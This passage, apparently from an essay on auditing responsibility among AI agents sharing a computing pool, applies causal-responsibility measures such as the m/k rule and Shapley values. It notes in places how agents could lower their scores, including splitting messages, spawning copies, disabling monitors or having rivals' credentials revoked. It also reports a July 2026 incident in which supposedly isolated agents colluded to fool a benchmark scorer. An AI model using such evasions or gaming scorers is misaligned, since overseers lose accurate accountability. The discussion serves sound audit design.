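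American tort law generally does not dilute responsibility in this way. Chockler and Halpern cite a standard principle that one wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because another also caused the injury. Suppose Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit Ned's $100 bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have shattered it. Each child has degree of responsibility 1/2, but under joint and several liability Ned can recover the full $100 from Suzy, rather than just $50, if Billy has no money. If the owner of a computing pool followed the same principle, A's operator could not halve its debt by pointing to B's request.

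### Counting messages or counting agents

The fractions in the table's third column are reasonable for independent applicants but misleading if A caused all the requests. When A sends one instruction to both S1 and S2, each assistant's request has degree 1/2, but A's instruction has degree 1, because removing it removes both requests. An auditor whose log begins with the requests would find only two causes, each with degree 1/2.

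A can get a lower score by sending each assistant a separate message instead of one message to both, without changing anything else it does. The causal model then has two variables for A's messages, and each message has degree of responsibility 1/2, because the other would have been enough for the release.

One remedy is to assign degrees of responsibility to agents instead of messages. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* extended the degree of responsibility to members of a team, and Triantafyllou and colleagues state the rule for agents that act repeatedly. For each cause and the contingency that helps to reveal it, let k be the total number of actions in both, and let m be the number of the agent's own actions in the cause. The agent's degree is the highest m/k across all causes. In this case, A's two messages form a joint cause, so m and k are both 2 and A's degree is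 1.

Under this rule, an agent can still lower its degree of responsibility by planning to try again. Triantafyllou and colleagues imagine an assassin who poisons a victim's water at the first opportunity and would have poisoned it at the second if he had not already done so. Saving the victim requires changing what he does at both times. The later action belongs to the contingency, so m is 1, k is 2 and his degree is 1/2. An assassin with no such plan would have degree 1 for the same poisoning. Triantafyllou and colleagues' revised rule does not count the agent's own actions in the contingency towards k, so both assassins have degree 1.

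The revised rule also replaces the highest value of m/k with a weighted average over all the causes. The choice of weights can change which agent is judged more responsible. In a simulated card game, two partners drew a five-round match 0–0, and the researchers found 19 combinations of cause and witness that showed how they could have won. When the method counted each distinct cause once, the first partner bore more responsibility. The larger share shifted to the second partner as the method also took account of alternative cards, contingencies and the points each change would have gained.

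Grading agents by m/k creates a further problem when B also files a request, because B's degree then depends on how many messages A sends. If A sends one instruction, A and B each have degree 1/2. If A sends two separate messages to its assistants, three actions must change to prevent the release, so A has degree 2/3 and B has 1/3. With nine messages, A has 9/10 and B has 1/10. B's degree falls even though its request is the same in every case and would have been enough alone. An agent could use this to lower a partner's degree of responsibility by sending the office many requests.

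We can avoid the problem by treating everything A did as a single choice. The causal model then has one variable for A, whose value lists all the messages A sent. A and B each have degree of responsibility 1/2, however many messages A sent. This meets the requirement that a score should not change when an agent is split into parts, provided we know which parts belong to the agent.

### A committee that A has persuaded

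In another grant variant, a committee of eleven decides by majority vote. Two members would have voted yes anyway, and A persuades the other nine, who would have voted no, so the vote is 11–0. Each member's vote has degree 1/6, as in any 11–0 vote. If A wrote to the nine members separately, each message also has degree 1/6, because five other votes would have to change before that message decided the result.

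None of these figures measures how much A mattered. Without A's messages, the vote would have been 2–9 and the pool would have kept its 40 units. The messages have a degree of responsibility of 1 if they are treated as a single choice. The m/k rule gives the same answer, because any six of the messages form a joint cause and all six are A's.

A needed to persuade only four members. If it had stopped there, the vote would have been 6–5, and each yes vote and each of the four messages would have had degree 1. Persuading five more meant that the release would still pass if any five members changed their minds, but it also lowered the degree of every vote and every message to 1/6.

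The minutes would show an 11–0 vote no matter what the members had thought beforehand. The next table varies the number of members who would have voted yes anyway, assuming that A persuades all the rest.

| Would have voted yes anyway | Persuaded by A | Vote without A | A's degree, messages as a single choice | A's degree by the m/k rule, one message per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 2–9 | 1 | 1 |
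| 5 | 6 | 5–6 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 6–5 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| 7 | 4 | 7–4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1 | 10–1 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

In the last three rows, the committee would have released the units without A. The m/k rule still gives A a high degree of responsibility when A persuaded four or five members, because it measures A's share of the smallest group of messages and votes that could have changed the result. The single-choice calculation counts how many other members would have had to change their votes for A to be pivotal. This calculation seems the better measure of A's influence, since the degree it gives drops sharply when the committee didn't need persuading.

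Both calculations depend on how the members would have voted without A, which the minutes do not record. Earlier drafts, past votes and the members' accounts could provide some evidence. If the members were AI agents, an auditor might be able to rerun the vote without A's messages.

### When several agents count as one

We can easily treat A's actions as a single choice if A wrote every message itself. If A instead started nine copies of itself and each copy wrote to one member, we have to decide whether the copies are part of A. We could, for example, group agents by a shared instruction, shared weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model responds) or a shared aim.

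*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) groups agents by the source of their authority. Each group, or "collection", consists of an AI agent and all the AI agents acting under authority derived from it, including temporary subagents, copies that persist in their own workflows, and existing agents to which the original agent delegates part of a task. The paper also notes that an agent can currently create others without registering them or recording the authority each acts under, so an auditor may be unable to reconstruct the collection afterwards.

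*How to Count AIs* (2026) instead counts agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. It raises the question of whether seventeen instances of Anthropic's model Claude are one agent or seventeen, and considers counting by model type, by instance or by shared goals. This principle is hard to apply because nobody can yet read a model's beliefs and desires from its weights. We have to infer them from behaviour, and agents from different companies can work together smoothly enough to look like one.

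A common instruction is the easiest ground to fit into a causal model, because the instruction is a variable on which the other agents' actions depend. If A told nine copies to write to the committee and none would have written without the instruction, A's instruction has a degree of responsibility of 1, whether or not we regard the copies as part of A. The same calculation works for subagents that run on a different model.

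Shared weights are a weaker reason for pooling two agents. Suppose A and B are instances of the same model working for two unrelated companies. Pooling them gives the pair a degree of responsibility of 1 for the release and makes A's operator accountable for a request that the other company's agent filed. But an intervention that stops A from asking leaves B's request in place, however similar the two agents are. The developer's training may have influenced both agents, and a causal model could include a variable for it, but that variable's degree of responsibility would measure the developer's influence, not A's.

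A common aim can identify groups that work together without anyone being in charge. But everyone who applies to the pool wants computing capacity, so a shared aim alone would put A and B in the same group. We also need evidence that the agents acted because of one another, for example that one filed its request only after another promised to do the same. So the evidence that justifies grouping agents by aim is largely evidence of causal dependence between them.

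The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would test any of these rules. Greenblatt investigated it with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their report describes agents that ran on several models and were supposed to be isolated from one another. Many of them nevertheless took assignments from the same organiser and shared the aim of fooling a benchmark's scorer. Together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone, so we can't assume that each agent's contribution would have been enough on its own.

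Degrees of responsibility depend on which agents the auditor pools together as one, and the auditor can pool too few or too many. If A starts a hundred copies and the auditor treats them as unrelated applicants, each has degree 1/100, even though a single decision by A started them all. If the auditor instead treats everyone who filed a request that day as one agent, the group has degree 1, but we don't learn who in it was responsible. Operators also have an interest in how agents are pooled, since the operator of a hundred copies would prefer to have them counted separately.

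### Joint ownership in the factories example

Changing who controls an action can change who is responsible, even if everyone's behaviour stays the same. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) illustrates this with three factories that must each dump waste into a lake. Factory F1 can use lake X or Y, F2 can use Y or Z, and F3 can use X or Z. The factories choose in order, each knowing the earlier choices. If two factories use the same lake, its fish die, and the harm to avoid is the death of fish in any lake.

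In this example, an agent is responsible for the harm if, at some point, it had a strategy that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did. This is stricter than being pivotal, which takes the others' actual behaviour as given.

Suppose F1 chooses X and F2 chooses Z. Fish will die whichever lake F3 uses, so F3 is not responsible. F1 and F2 are not responsible either, because neither could have guaranteed a safe outcome when later factories could still choose badly. Mohsen and Naumov call this a responsibility gap. Fish die in six of the eight possible sequences of choices, and nobody is responsible in four of those six.

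If one company owns F1 and F2 and another owns F3, the gap remains in the same four sequences. But if one company owns F2 and F3, the gap disappears. After F1 chooses X, that company can send its waste to Y and Z, and after F1 chooses Y, it can use Z and X. It could always have saved the fish, so it is responsible in all six harmful sequences.

The gap is partly due to the strict definition. Suppose F1 uses X, F2 uses Z and F3 uses X. If we hold the choices of F2 and F3 fixed, F1 could have saved all the fish by using Y, so its choice has a degree of responsibility of 1. Another definition mentioned by Mohsen and Naumov assigns responsibility to whichever agent removed the last chance of a harmless outcome. That agent is F2, since a safe outcome was still possible until it chose Z. So for the same sequence of events, nobody is responsible under the strict definition, F1 is responsible under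 the second and F2 is responsible under the third.

Mohsen and Naumov also describe a version in which AI agents make the decisions for six factories. Four factories can reach each lake, and its fish die only if all four use it. The factories act in order from F1 to F6. The table shows how many agents are responsible whenever fish die.

| Division of control | Agents in total | Agents responsible if fish die |
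|---|---|---|
| One agent controls all six factories | 1 | 1 |
| Three agents control F1 and F4, F2 and F5, and F3 and F6 | 3 | 2 |
| Two agents control F1 to F3 and F4 to F6 | 2 | 2 |

Whenever a division of control makes at least k agents responsible for every harmful outcome, a division among only k agents can provably do the same. Adding agents does not in itself add anyone who could have prevented the harm.

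Mohsen and Naumov recommend arrangements with two responsible agents as a defence against a single rogue agent, because the other agent can still prevent the harm. This defence works only if the two agents are independent. If both follow instructions from the same orchestrator, a rogue orchestrator controls all six factories, and the arrangement is no safer than one with a single agent. Pooling too little can therefore make a system appear safer than it is, as well as making an agent appear less responsible.

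### Belonging to a group that was enough

The strict definition also leaves a gap in simultaneous votes. Mohsen and Naumov give the example of three agents who vote unanimously to kill a cat when two votes would have been enough. No voter could have saved the cat alone, and no single vote guaranteed its death. A definition based on best effort holds all three responsible, because a vote to spare the cat could have helped and could not have made things worse. But this definition makes sense only when everyone acts once and at the same time, so it doesn't apply to most of what AI agents do.

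Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, use a definition that also covers longer sequences of actions. In their example, three men push a car off a cliff, although two would have been enough. None of them guaranteed the outcome and none could have prevented it alone. Parker and colleagues nevertheless count all three as having *contributive responsibility*, a notion they adapt from Braham and van Hees. An agent has contributive responsibility for an outcome if it belongs to a group that meets two conditions:

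- The group's actions guaranteed the outcome, whatever everyone else did.
- The actions of the group without that agent did not guarantee it.

Each man qualifies because any two of the men were enough to push the car over, but one alone was not. The definition resembles the NESS test, with sets of agents in place of sets of events. It also closes the gap in the factories example. When F1 uses X, F2 uses Z and F3 uses X, the choices of F1 and F2 together guarantee that fish die, and so do those of F1 and F3. No single factory's choice in either pair would guarantee this alone, so all three factories have contributive responsibility.

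Parker and colleagues prove that whenever an outcome occurs, either it was inevitable or at least one agent has contributive responsibility for it. To see why, we start with the group of all agents, whose actions together produced the outcome, and remove agents one at a time. If the outcome was not inevitable, the empty group does not guarantee it. So at some point, removing an agent must turn a group that guaranteed the outcome into one that did not, and that agent has contributive responsibility.

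They also show why an agent should not excuse itself by pointing to the others. If every agent chooses a plan that could never make it pivotal for a bad outcome, the outcome will occur only if it was inevitable. In the grant variant with applicant B, A's request was not pivotal, but it would have been if B had not filed one. An agent that follows this rule would therefore not file the request, and if both applicants followed it, no units would leave the pool.

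Contributive responsibility guarantees that somebody is responsible and is useful for finding everyone who took part, but it can't show whether A's contribution was large or small. A voter in a 6–5 election and a voter in a 1001–0 election both have contributive responsibility for the victory, and so does each of the n applicants in the first table.

Contributive responsibility can also miss an agent that works through others. Parker and colleagues represent each agent's plan as a fixed sequence of actions. In the basic grant case, the assistant's request and the officer's approval together guarantee the release, even if we remove A from the group. A therefore has no contributive responsibility unless we specify in the model that the assistant could not file without an instruction. Similarly, the committee's votes guarantee the release, so A has no contributive responsibility for persuading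 nine members to cast them.

The philosopher Derek Parfit offers another way to identify the group without leaving out the instigator. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he discusses two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter makes the victim worse off than he would otherwise have been. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, so it is a mistake to consider only the effects of each act separately. He identifies the people who together cause a harm as the smallest group such that, if they had all acted differently, the harm would not have occurred.

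In the grant variant with two applicants, A and B form such a group, and they are also a joint cause under the modified HP definition. In the basic case, A qualifies alone, because the release would not have happened without its instruction. Parfit's criterion does not require a group's members to have an agreement, shared weights or a shared aim, so it can apply to agents that have never communicated.

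When a motion has more votes than it needs, however, there is more than one smallest group that could have changed the result. In an 11–0 vote, any six members could have done so by all voting no. There are 462 such groups, and each member belongs to 252 of them. The criterion then shows that each member was part of what the committee did together, but it provides no reason to single out one group of six.

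## What happens when one cause acts first and a backup stands ready?

In preemption, unlike overdetermination, the second potential cause is a backup that doesn't contribute to the outcome. An auditor will usually want to count the request that moved the units and disregard the backup. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) rejects one candidate definition of causation solely because it doesn't distinguish the two.

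### Early preemption, late preemption and trumping

In early preemption, the backup never starts. Suppose applicant B watches the queue and files only if nobody else has, so that B = 1 − S1. H approves if either request arrives. A gives its instruction, S1 files, B does not, and 40 units leave the pool. Without the instruction, B would have filed and the units would have left anyway, so the instruction is not a but-for cause. Under the modified HP definition, we can hold B at its actual value of 0 while removing the instruction. No request then arrives and the units stay in the pool, so A's instruction is a cause.

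In late preemption, the backup starts but arrives second. B files its request regardless of what S1 does, and the request reaches H after he has released the units. As in the rock-throwing example, the model needs extra variables. Let R1 be 1 if H acts on S1's request, and let R2 be 1 if he acts on B's, which happens only if B has filed and R1 is 0. With R2 held at 0, the release depends on A's instruction, so that instruction is a cause. B's request is not a cause, because R1 stays at 1 without it.

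In trumping, nothing stops or delays the backup, but a rule gives the other cause priority. Halpern and Pearl discuss two examples in *Causes and Explanations*. In one, a law of magic makes the first spell cast on any day take effect at midnight. Merlin casts a spell, and Morgana casts the same spell later that day. In the other, which comes from Bas van Fraassen, a major and a sergeant both order their soldiers to charge. The philosophers Jonathan Schaffer and David Lewis hold that only the major's order causes the charge, because soldiers obey the higher rank. In Halpern and Pearl's simplest models, both spells and both orders are causes.

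For a grant version, suppose that H follows an urgent message if there is one and considers ordinary requests only if there isn't. S1, on A's instruction, sends an urgent request for a release, and B sends an ordinary one. H reads both and releases the units. The result depends on what else A could have done:

- If urgent messages can only ask for a release, the case is the same as overdetermination. Without A's instruction, H would have followed B's request, so the two are a joint cause under the modified definition.
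- If an urgent message can also order H to hold the units, A's instruction is a but-for cause, because A could have stopped the release. B's request is then not even part of a cause under the modified definition, although it is still a cause under the original and updated ones.

If the model includes a further variable for "the ordinary request that H takes into account", B does not count as a cause of the release under any version. The variable's actual value is "none", and with that value B's request can't produce a release. Halpern and Pearl accept that their framework can represent trumping only if the modeller spells out how the trumping works.

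### Half the responsibility for a sole cause

Chockler and Halpern's introduction gives Suzy a degree of responsibility of 1/2 for the broken bottle and Billy 0, although her throw is the only cause. Their worked example gives her 1/2 only in the model without the "hits" variables. With those variables, her degree is 1, as in the earlier calculation. Chockler and Halpern add that we may want to exclude a setting in which Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's accurate throw misses. Her throw is then pivotal only if Billy doesn't throw, which is one change, so her degree is again 1/2. (Their closing discussion gives "0 or 1/2", apparently a slip for 1 or 1/2.)

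The late request in the grant case has the same structure. In the table, the coarse model has variables only for the requests and the release, and the fine model adds R1 and R2.

| Model and method | A's instruction | B's late request |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse model, either formula | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Fine model, counting changed values | 1 | 0 |
| Fine model, counting changed values, excluding settings where H ignores a valid request | 1/2 | 0 |
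| Fine model, counting the cause and the variables held fixed | 1/2 | 0 |

The last two methods lower A's degree further as more late requests arrive. If nine applicants file after S1, and the model includes a variable for whether H acts on each of their requests, A's degree is 1/10, even if H never opened any of them.

The choice of method also affects blame. Chockler and Halpern suppose that Suzy considers four situations equally likely before she throws: Billy has already broken the bottle, both rocks will hit together, hers will hit first, or Billy won't throw. Her degrees of responsibility in these situations are 0, 1/2, 1 and 1, and her degree of blame is their average, 5/8. If we exclude the setting in which Billy throws and misses, her degree of responsibility for hitting first falls to 1/2, which lowers her degree of blame to 1/2.

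A degree of responsibility of 1/2 for a sole cause reflects both what the agent did and what would have happened without it. Replaceability matters when measuring power. If B's request is already on its way, shutting A out of the pool saves nothing. An agent whose services others rely on can demand little in return if a substitute is ready. An overseer deciding where to put a control therefore needs to know about the backups.

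An agent's replaceability does not matter when we want to know who caused the loss. S1's request, H's approval and the transfer would have been the same if B had not existed. If B had withdrawn its request a moment before it reached H, A's degree of responsibility would have risen from 1/2 to 1, although A would have done the same thing and the pool would have lost the same amount. Theories of harm face the same problem. In an example from *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Batman dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball would have killed him. If harming someone means leaving him worse off than he would otherwise have been, the heart attack did not harm Batman, which is hard to accept.

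The law may not settle which reading is right. Chockler and Halpern expect that, under standard legal practice, Billy would be partly responsible for the broken bottle even though his rock arrived too late. The reason may be that he tried to break it, but that attempt is separate from the damage itself.

A's instruction deserves full credit as a cause of moving the 40 units. Removing it would have saved 0 units if B wanted 40, and 30 units if B wanted only 10. The degree of responsibility is 1/2 in both cases, so it shows neither who moved the units nor how many would have been saved. An auditor would do better to report separately whether the action produced the outcome and how much would have changed without it.

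### Agents that would have tried again

An agent can also be its own backup. In an example from Triantafyllou and colleagues, an assassin poisons a victim's water at the first chance and would otherwise have done so at the second. The equations are the same as in early preemption, with the assassin's later action in place of B's request.

To save the victim, we have to stop the assassin both times, so the but-for test gives an odd joint cause of death: poisoning the water at the first chance and *not* poisoning it at the second. Triantafyllou and colleagues object that the second action would change only because the assassin would have found the water clean. They therefore treat that action as part of the contingency, and the poisoning alone is the cause, as it is under the modified HP definition.

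The m/k rule still gives him a degree of responsibility of only 1/2, compared with 1 for an assassin who would have given up after one attempt. If he has n chances and firmly intends to use them until one succeeds, the degree falls to 1/n.

Software often retries failed requests. Suppose A will repeat its instruction up to four times if no units arrive, which makes it as likely to succeed as if it had sent five independent requests at once. If the first attempt succeeds, A has sent only one instruction, but its degree of responsibility is 1/5, when it would have been 1 without the planned retries. This is wrong on either reading of responsibility. A took the units with or without the planned retries, and being ready to retry gives it more power over the outcome because blocking one request would not stop it.

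Triantafyllou and colleagues' revised rule corrects this by subtracting w, the number of the agent's own actions in the contingency, from k:

k = (actions in the cause) + (actions in the contingency) − w

For the persistent assassin, k is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. For A with four possible retries, k is 1 + 4 − 4 = 1. Both therefore have degree 1.

The correction applies only to the agent's own actions, so the result depends on which agents we count as one. Suppose a copy of A is running the same task and would have filed the request if A had not. The contingency then includes the copy's possible request. If we treat the copy as a separate agent, w is 0 and A's degree is 1/2. If we count the two as one agent, w is 1 and the degree is 1. When copies are treated as separate agents, an operator could therefore regain the lower degree that the correction removes for persistence by having a standby copy do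 the retrying.

The revised rule also averages over causes, which creates a different problem. In the basic grant case, A's instruction, S1's request and H's approval are three separate causes. If we weight them equally, A's average is (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3. If ten more assistants relay the instruction, it falls to 1/13. Delegation would then reduce A's score. The older rule, which takes the highest m/k, prevents this. An auditor could keep the older rule and add only the correction for the agent's own contingent actions.

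Their experiments suggest that the distinction between causes and contingencies often matters when agents act repeatedly. They analysed 50 games of a team card game at each of five deck sizes. In half the six-round games, at least two of the partners' 12 actions counted as parts of causes under the modified HP definition but belonged to the contingency under the researchers' criterion. Correcting such errors could substantially change the degrees of responsibility, and Chockler and Halpern's rule was the most sensitive to them. The players followed simple fixed policies, so these errors may be more or less frequent with language-model agents.

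### Coarse and fine models of the same events

The coarse and fine models of the late request describe the same events, but B's degree is 1/2 in the coarse model and 0 in the fine one. Both can correctly predict whether units leave the pool for every combination of requests, so we can't choose between them by checking those predictions. We need evidence of which request H acted on.

Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, argues for a "principle of presumption", under which, roughly, we may regard a possible cause as preempted only if we have independent evidence that it was. Without that evidence, we should assume that it contributed.

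He shows with an example that the modified HP definition violates this principle. Julie gives Bob a whole dose of poison, which is enough to kill him, and Jane gives him half a dose.

- If Julie could have given nothing, her action is a but-for cause, because Jane's half dose alone would not have killed Bob. Jane's action is not even part of a cause.
- If Julie's only alternative was half a dose, changing her action alone would not have saved Bob, because the two half doses would still have killed him. Both actions have to change, so Jane's is part of a joint cause.

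Jane and Julie each do the same thing in both versions, so Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's causal status should depend on an option that Julie didn't take. The amounts make the result even stranger. If Jane gives 1 percent of a dose and Julie gives 99 percent, Jane's action is a cause. But if Jane gives 99 percent and Julie gives a whole dose when she could have given nothing, Jane's action is neither a cause nor part of one. He concludes that a theory of causation should count contributions to the outcome, including Jane's in every case.

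In the earlier pollution example, only the older definitions depended on what another party could have done. The poisoning example shows that the modified definition can have the same problem.

Dyrkolbotn's presumption is a sensible way to avoid guessing who came first. It is harsher as a rule for assigning responsibility, because B would count as a contributor until somebody found a record showing that it wasn't one. If no record shows which request H acted on, the auditor could instead report that B's degree of responsibility is either 0 or 1/2.

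The choice of variables can also determine whether an agent that only selects a route is a cause. In an example from Ned Hall, an engineer flips a switch that sends a train along the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks meet again further on, so the train arrives either way. Halpern compares three models:

| Variables for the tracks | Original and updated HP | Modified HP |
|---|---|---|
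| Which track the train takes | not a cause | not a cause |
| Whether each track is blocked | cause | not a cause |
| Whether the train travels on each track | cause | cause |

In the last model, if we hold "the train travels on the left track" at its actual value of 0 and set the switch to the left, the train takes neither track and never arrives. Halpern replies that such a world is less normal than the actual one, so the extended definition excludes it. A subagent that sends A's request through one gateway when another would have worked equally well is in the engineer's position. Without the appeal to normality, an auditor could make the subagent count as a cause of the release by giving each gateway its own variable.

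### Protection against a threat that never came

The versions of the HP definition differ on the earlier example of the unneeded antidote, known as bogus prevention. The antidote is a cause of the victim's survival under the original and updated versions, but under the modified version it is only part of a cause, together with the assassin's decision not to use the poison. Halpern finds the modified version's result fairly reasonable, since the victim would have died with the poison and without the antidote, but he also considers the view that an outcome everyone expected needs no cause.

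The antidote's degree of responsibility is 1/2 under either formula. By the same reasoning, an agent that installs a filter against improper requests is responsible to degree 1/2 for the pool still holding 100 units, even if nobody has ever sent an improper request. If we used this measure to reward protective agents, we would reward protection against threats that do not exist.

Halpern and Hitchcock's appeal to normality excludes the antidote by comparing its witness with the actual world. Halpern argues that no classification of contingencies made independently of the actual situation can solve the problem, so a fixed list of far-fetched contingencies can't replace this comparison.

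A variation shows why the equations alone are not enough. Suppose the assassin poisons the coffee only because the bodyguard has added the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), by Halpern and Hitchcock, points out that this story has the same equations as ordinary preemption. In the early-preemption version of the grant case, B files exactly when S1 does not, and the units go if either files. Here, there is no poison exactly when there is no antidote, and the victim survives if there is an antidote or no poison.

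The HP definition therefore treats the two stories alike, counting S1's request as a cause of the release and the antidote as a cause of survival. Most people would accept the first result but reject the second, because the antidote only neutralised a danger it had brought about. The same could happen if a security team attacks a pool only when the pool's monitor is on. The monitor would count as a cause of the pool's survival because it blocks the attack, although the pool would have been safe with the monitor off.

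Halpern and Hitchcock distinguish the stories by their witnesses. In ordinary preemption, the witness is a world in which neither the main cause nor the backup acts, and they judge that world more normal than the actual one. In the antidote story, the witness is a world in which the assassin poisons the coffee even though the antidote, his reason for poisoning it, is absent. They judge that world less normal than the actual one.

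This solution works less well for requests for computing capacity, which are ordinary events, than for poisoning, where we can easily agree that a world without poisoners is more normal. The witness for A's instruction is also a world in which B fails to file although its rule tells it to. If we judge that world less normal than the actual one, A's instruction loses its witness, as Suzy's throw did earlier. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest adding a variable for whether the backup is ready. The witness can then be a world in which B is offline, which violates none of the equations. This option is available only under the original and updated definitions, because the modified one does not let us change B's readiness from its actual value.

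### Requiring an unbroken path

Another approach first checks whether anything led from the action to the outcome, and considers alternatives only afterwards. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, use such a production test in an auditing system for groups of machines and AI agents. Every message states its intended effect and cites the earlier messages it acts on. A message can be a cause only if its stated effect came about and contributed to the state that made the outcome true. The system then uses the modified HP definition to grade the messages that pass.

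This deals with the late request. H's approval cites S1's request and not B's, so B has degree 0 whatever its request contained. The citations provide the same information as R1 and R2, but each is a statement by whoever wrote the message, and a signature proves who made the statement but not that it is true.

Du and Chen also describe an insider who causes harm only when an innocent agent's message is present, and who cites that message. The innocent agent then passes the production test and is a but-for cause with degree 1. Their system avoids finding the innocent agent guilty only because it also requires that the agent broke a registered duty.

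A production test also does not determine the degree of responsibility of a cause that passes it. If we remove B's late request from the model after it fails the test, A's instruction becomes a but-for cause with degree 1. If we keep the request in the fine model and count R2 as a variable held fixed, A's degree is still 1/2, so the backup lowers A's degree even though the test excludes it as a cause.

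Omissions are harder to handle because a supervisor who never sends a required order to halt has sent no message, so no path of messages can lead from the omission to the outcome. Du and Chen add a variable for each action that a duty required but nobody took. The supervisor's silence can then be a cause without also counting the silence of bystanders who had no duty to intervene. Halpern similarly uses normality to select the one doctor assigned to a patient. Du and Chen's method has the advantage of writing the duties down in advance, but it won't detect an omission that nobody thought to prohibit.

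An agent can also bring about an outcome by removing an obstacle. Suppose a spending limiter would have blocked S1's request, but another agent, D, switched the limiter off beforehand. The release would not have happened without D's action, so that action is a but-for cause with degree 1. But D never contacted S1 or H, and no message from D is on the path from S1's request through H's approval to the pool. A test that counts only paths of messages from the agent to the outcome would therefore give D a score of zero. An agent could evade such a test by disabling monitors or getting rivals' credentials revoked instead of making requests itself.

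We could treat the missing block as a step on the path, which would connect D to the release. But if every missing obstacle counts as a step, the test excludes much less. B's failure to withdraw S1's request, or anyone else's failure to interrupt H, could also count as a step. We would need a list of relevant obstacles, just as we need a list of duties for omissions.

| Action and outcome | But-for cause? | Path of messages or physical effects? | Modified HP |
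|---|---|---|---|
| A's instruction, with B's request arriving late; units released | no | yes | cause |
| B's late request; units released | no | no | not a cause |
| D switches off the limiter; units released | yes | no | cause |
| Supervisor omits a required halt that would have worked; units released | yes | no | cause |
| Filter against requests that nobody sent; pool keeps its units | no | no | part of a cause |

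Given the table, we could use the production test only for actions that fail the but-for test. A's instruction would then count as a cause because of its path to the pool, and D's action and the supervisor's omission would count because the release depended on them. B's late request and the unused filter would not count. This seems better than requiring a path in every case, but it still fails when an agent that removes an obstacle has a backup. If another agent stood ready to switch off the limiter in D's place, the release would not depend on D, and no path would lead from D to the pool. The modified HP definition would still count D's action as a cause, because it lets us hold the backup at its actual value.

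## Can degrees of responsibility be turned into shares of a resource pool?

The degree of responsibility applies to events that either happen or don't, such as a candidate's victory, whereas a pool of computing capacity is an amount. A degree of 1/2 measures how close an agent's action came to being pivotal, so the pool's owner can't use it to work out how many units the agent supplied or took.

We could try to turn degrees of responsibility for events into shares of an amount by considering each level of the pool separately. Suppose a pool holds 10 units, agent A adds 30 and agent B adds 20, so it ends up with 60. Each agent's only alternative was to add nothing. For any level t, "the pool holds at least t units" is a yes-or-no event, and we can calculate each agent's degree of responsibility for it. Neither agent is responsible for the first 10 units, which were already there. The table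 covers the other 50.

| Level t | Units in this range | A's degree | B's degree | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 10, up to 30 | 20 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 10 | 10 |
| above 30, up to 40 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| above 40, up to 60 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | | | 40 | 30 |

In the lowest range, either contribution alone would have been enough to reach the level. In the middle range, A's 30 units alone would have been enough, but B's 20 would not. In the highest range, it takes both contributions, and each agent gets full credit for the same 20 units. The credits therefore add up to 70, although the pool gained only 50.

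Scaling the credits down to a total of 50 gives A about 28.6 units and B about 21.4, which is still wrong, since A added 30 and B added 20. The but-for test gives the correct totals because it assigns both agents 0 in the lowest range and matches the degrees of responsibility in the other two.

As in the pollution example, the result can also depend on what the agents could have done. If A could have added any amount up to 30, B's degree in the middle range would be 1/2 under the original and updated HP definitions, and the credits would total 75.

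Some effects depend on how much is left in the pool. Suppose a job can't run unless a pool of 100 units has at least 20 left. A draws 10 units and B draws 85, which leaves 5. Without A's draw, 15 would have been left, which is still too few, so A took 10 units but did not cause the job to fail. If A had drawn 40 and B 50, each would have been a but-for cause of the failure. An agent's share of the units taken therefore doesn't determine its responsibility for the effects of the shortage.

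### The Shapley value

Economists first used the Shapley value to divide a financial surplus among producers who had worked together, as *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) recounts. The rule needs a figure v(S) for every group S of agents, namely the amount that S would produce if everyone outside it held back. We then imagine the agents joining one at a time and credit each with the increase when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of joining. For agent i among n agents,

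φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every group S that does not include i. The first factor is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

If A adds 30 units to the pool and B adds 20, whichever joins first, their Shapley values are 30 and 20. Shapley values always add up to the total because the successive increases add up to it in every joining order.

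Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, use three axioms to justify the rule:

- Efficiency: the shares of all the agents add up to the total.
- Symmetry: renaming the agents does not change their shares.
- Strong monotonicity: if an agent adds at least as much to every group in one situation as in another, its share is at least as large in the first.

H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity. Together, these conditions imply that an agent that adds nothing to any group gets nothing. By strong monotonicity, its share is the same as it would be if no group could produce anything, in which case efficiency and symmetry give everyone 0.

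The rule is less informative when contributions interact. Suppose A and B each file a request and the pool releases 30 units. In one case, either request alone would have been enough, and in the other, both were needed.

| Measure, for each agent | Either request is enough | Both requests are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Units it would have obtained alone | 30 | 0 |
| Units that would have stayed without it (but-for) | 0 | 30 |
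| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 15 | 15 |

With two agents, the Shapley value is the average of the first two rows, so it is the same in both cases. An overseer who wants to know whether blocking A would protect the pool needs the but-for figure, because blocking A saves nothing in the first case and all 30 units in the second.

The orders of joining are also hypothetical. Suppose a pool has 50 units left, A asks for 40 and B asks for 30, and the office serves them in order of arrival. A arrives first and gets 40, which leaves 10 for B. The Shapley value averages this order with the reverse one. A would get 40 units if it came first and 20 if it came second, so its share is 30. B would get 30 if it came first and 10 if it came second, so its share is 20. These shares might fairly measure how much each agent's demand strained the pool, but the owner should use the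 log to bill them for what they took.

### Splitting an agent changes its share

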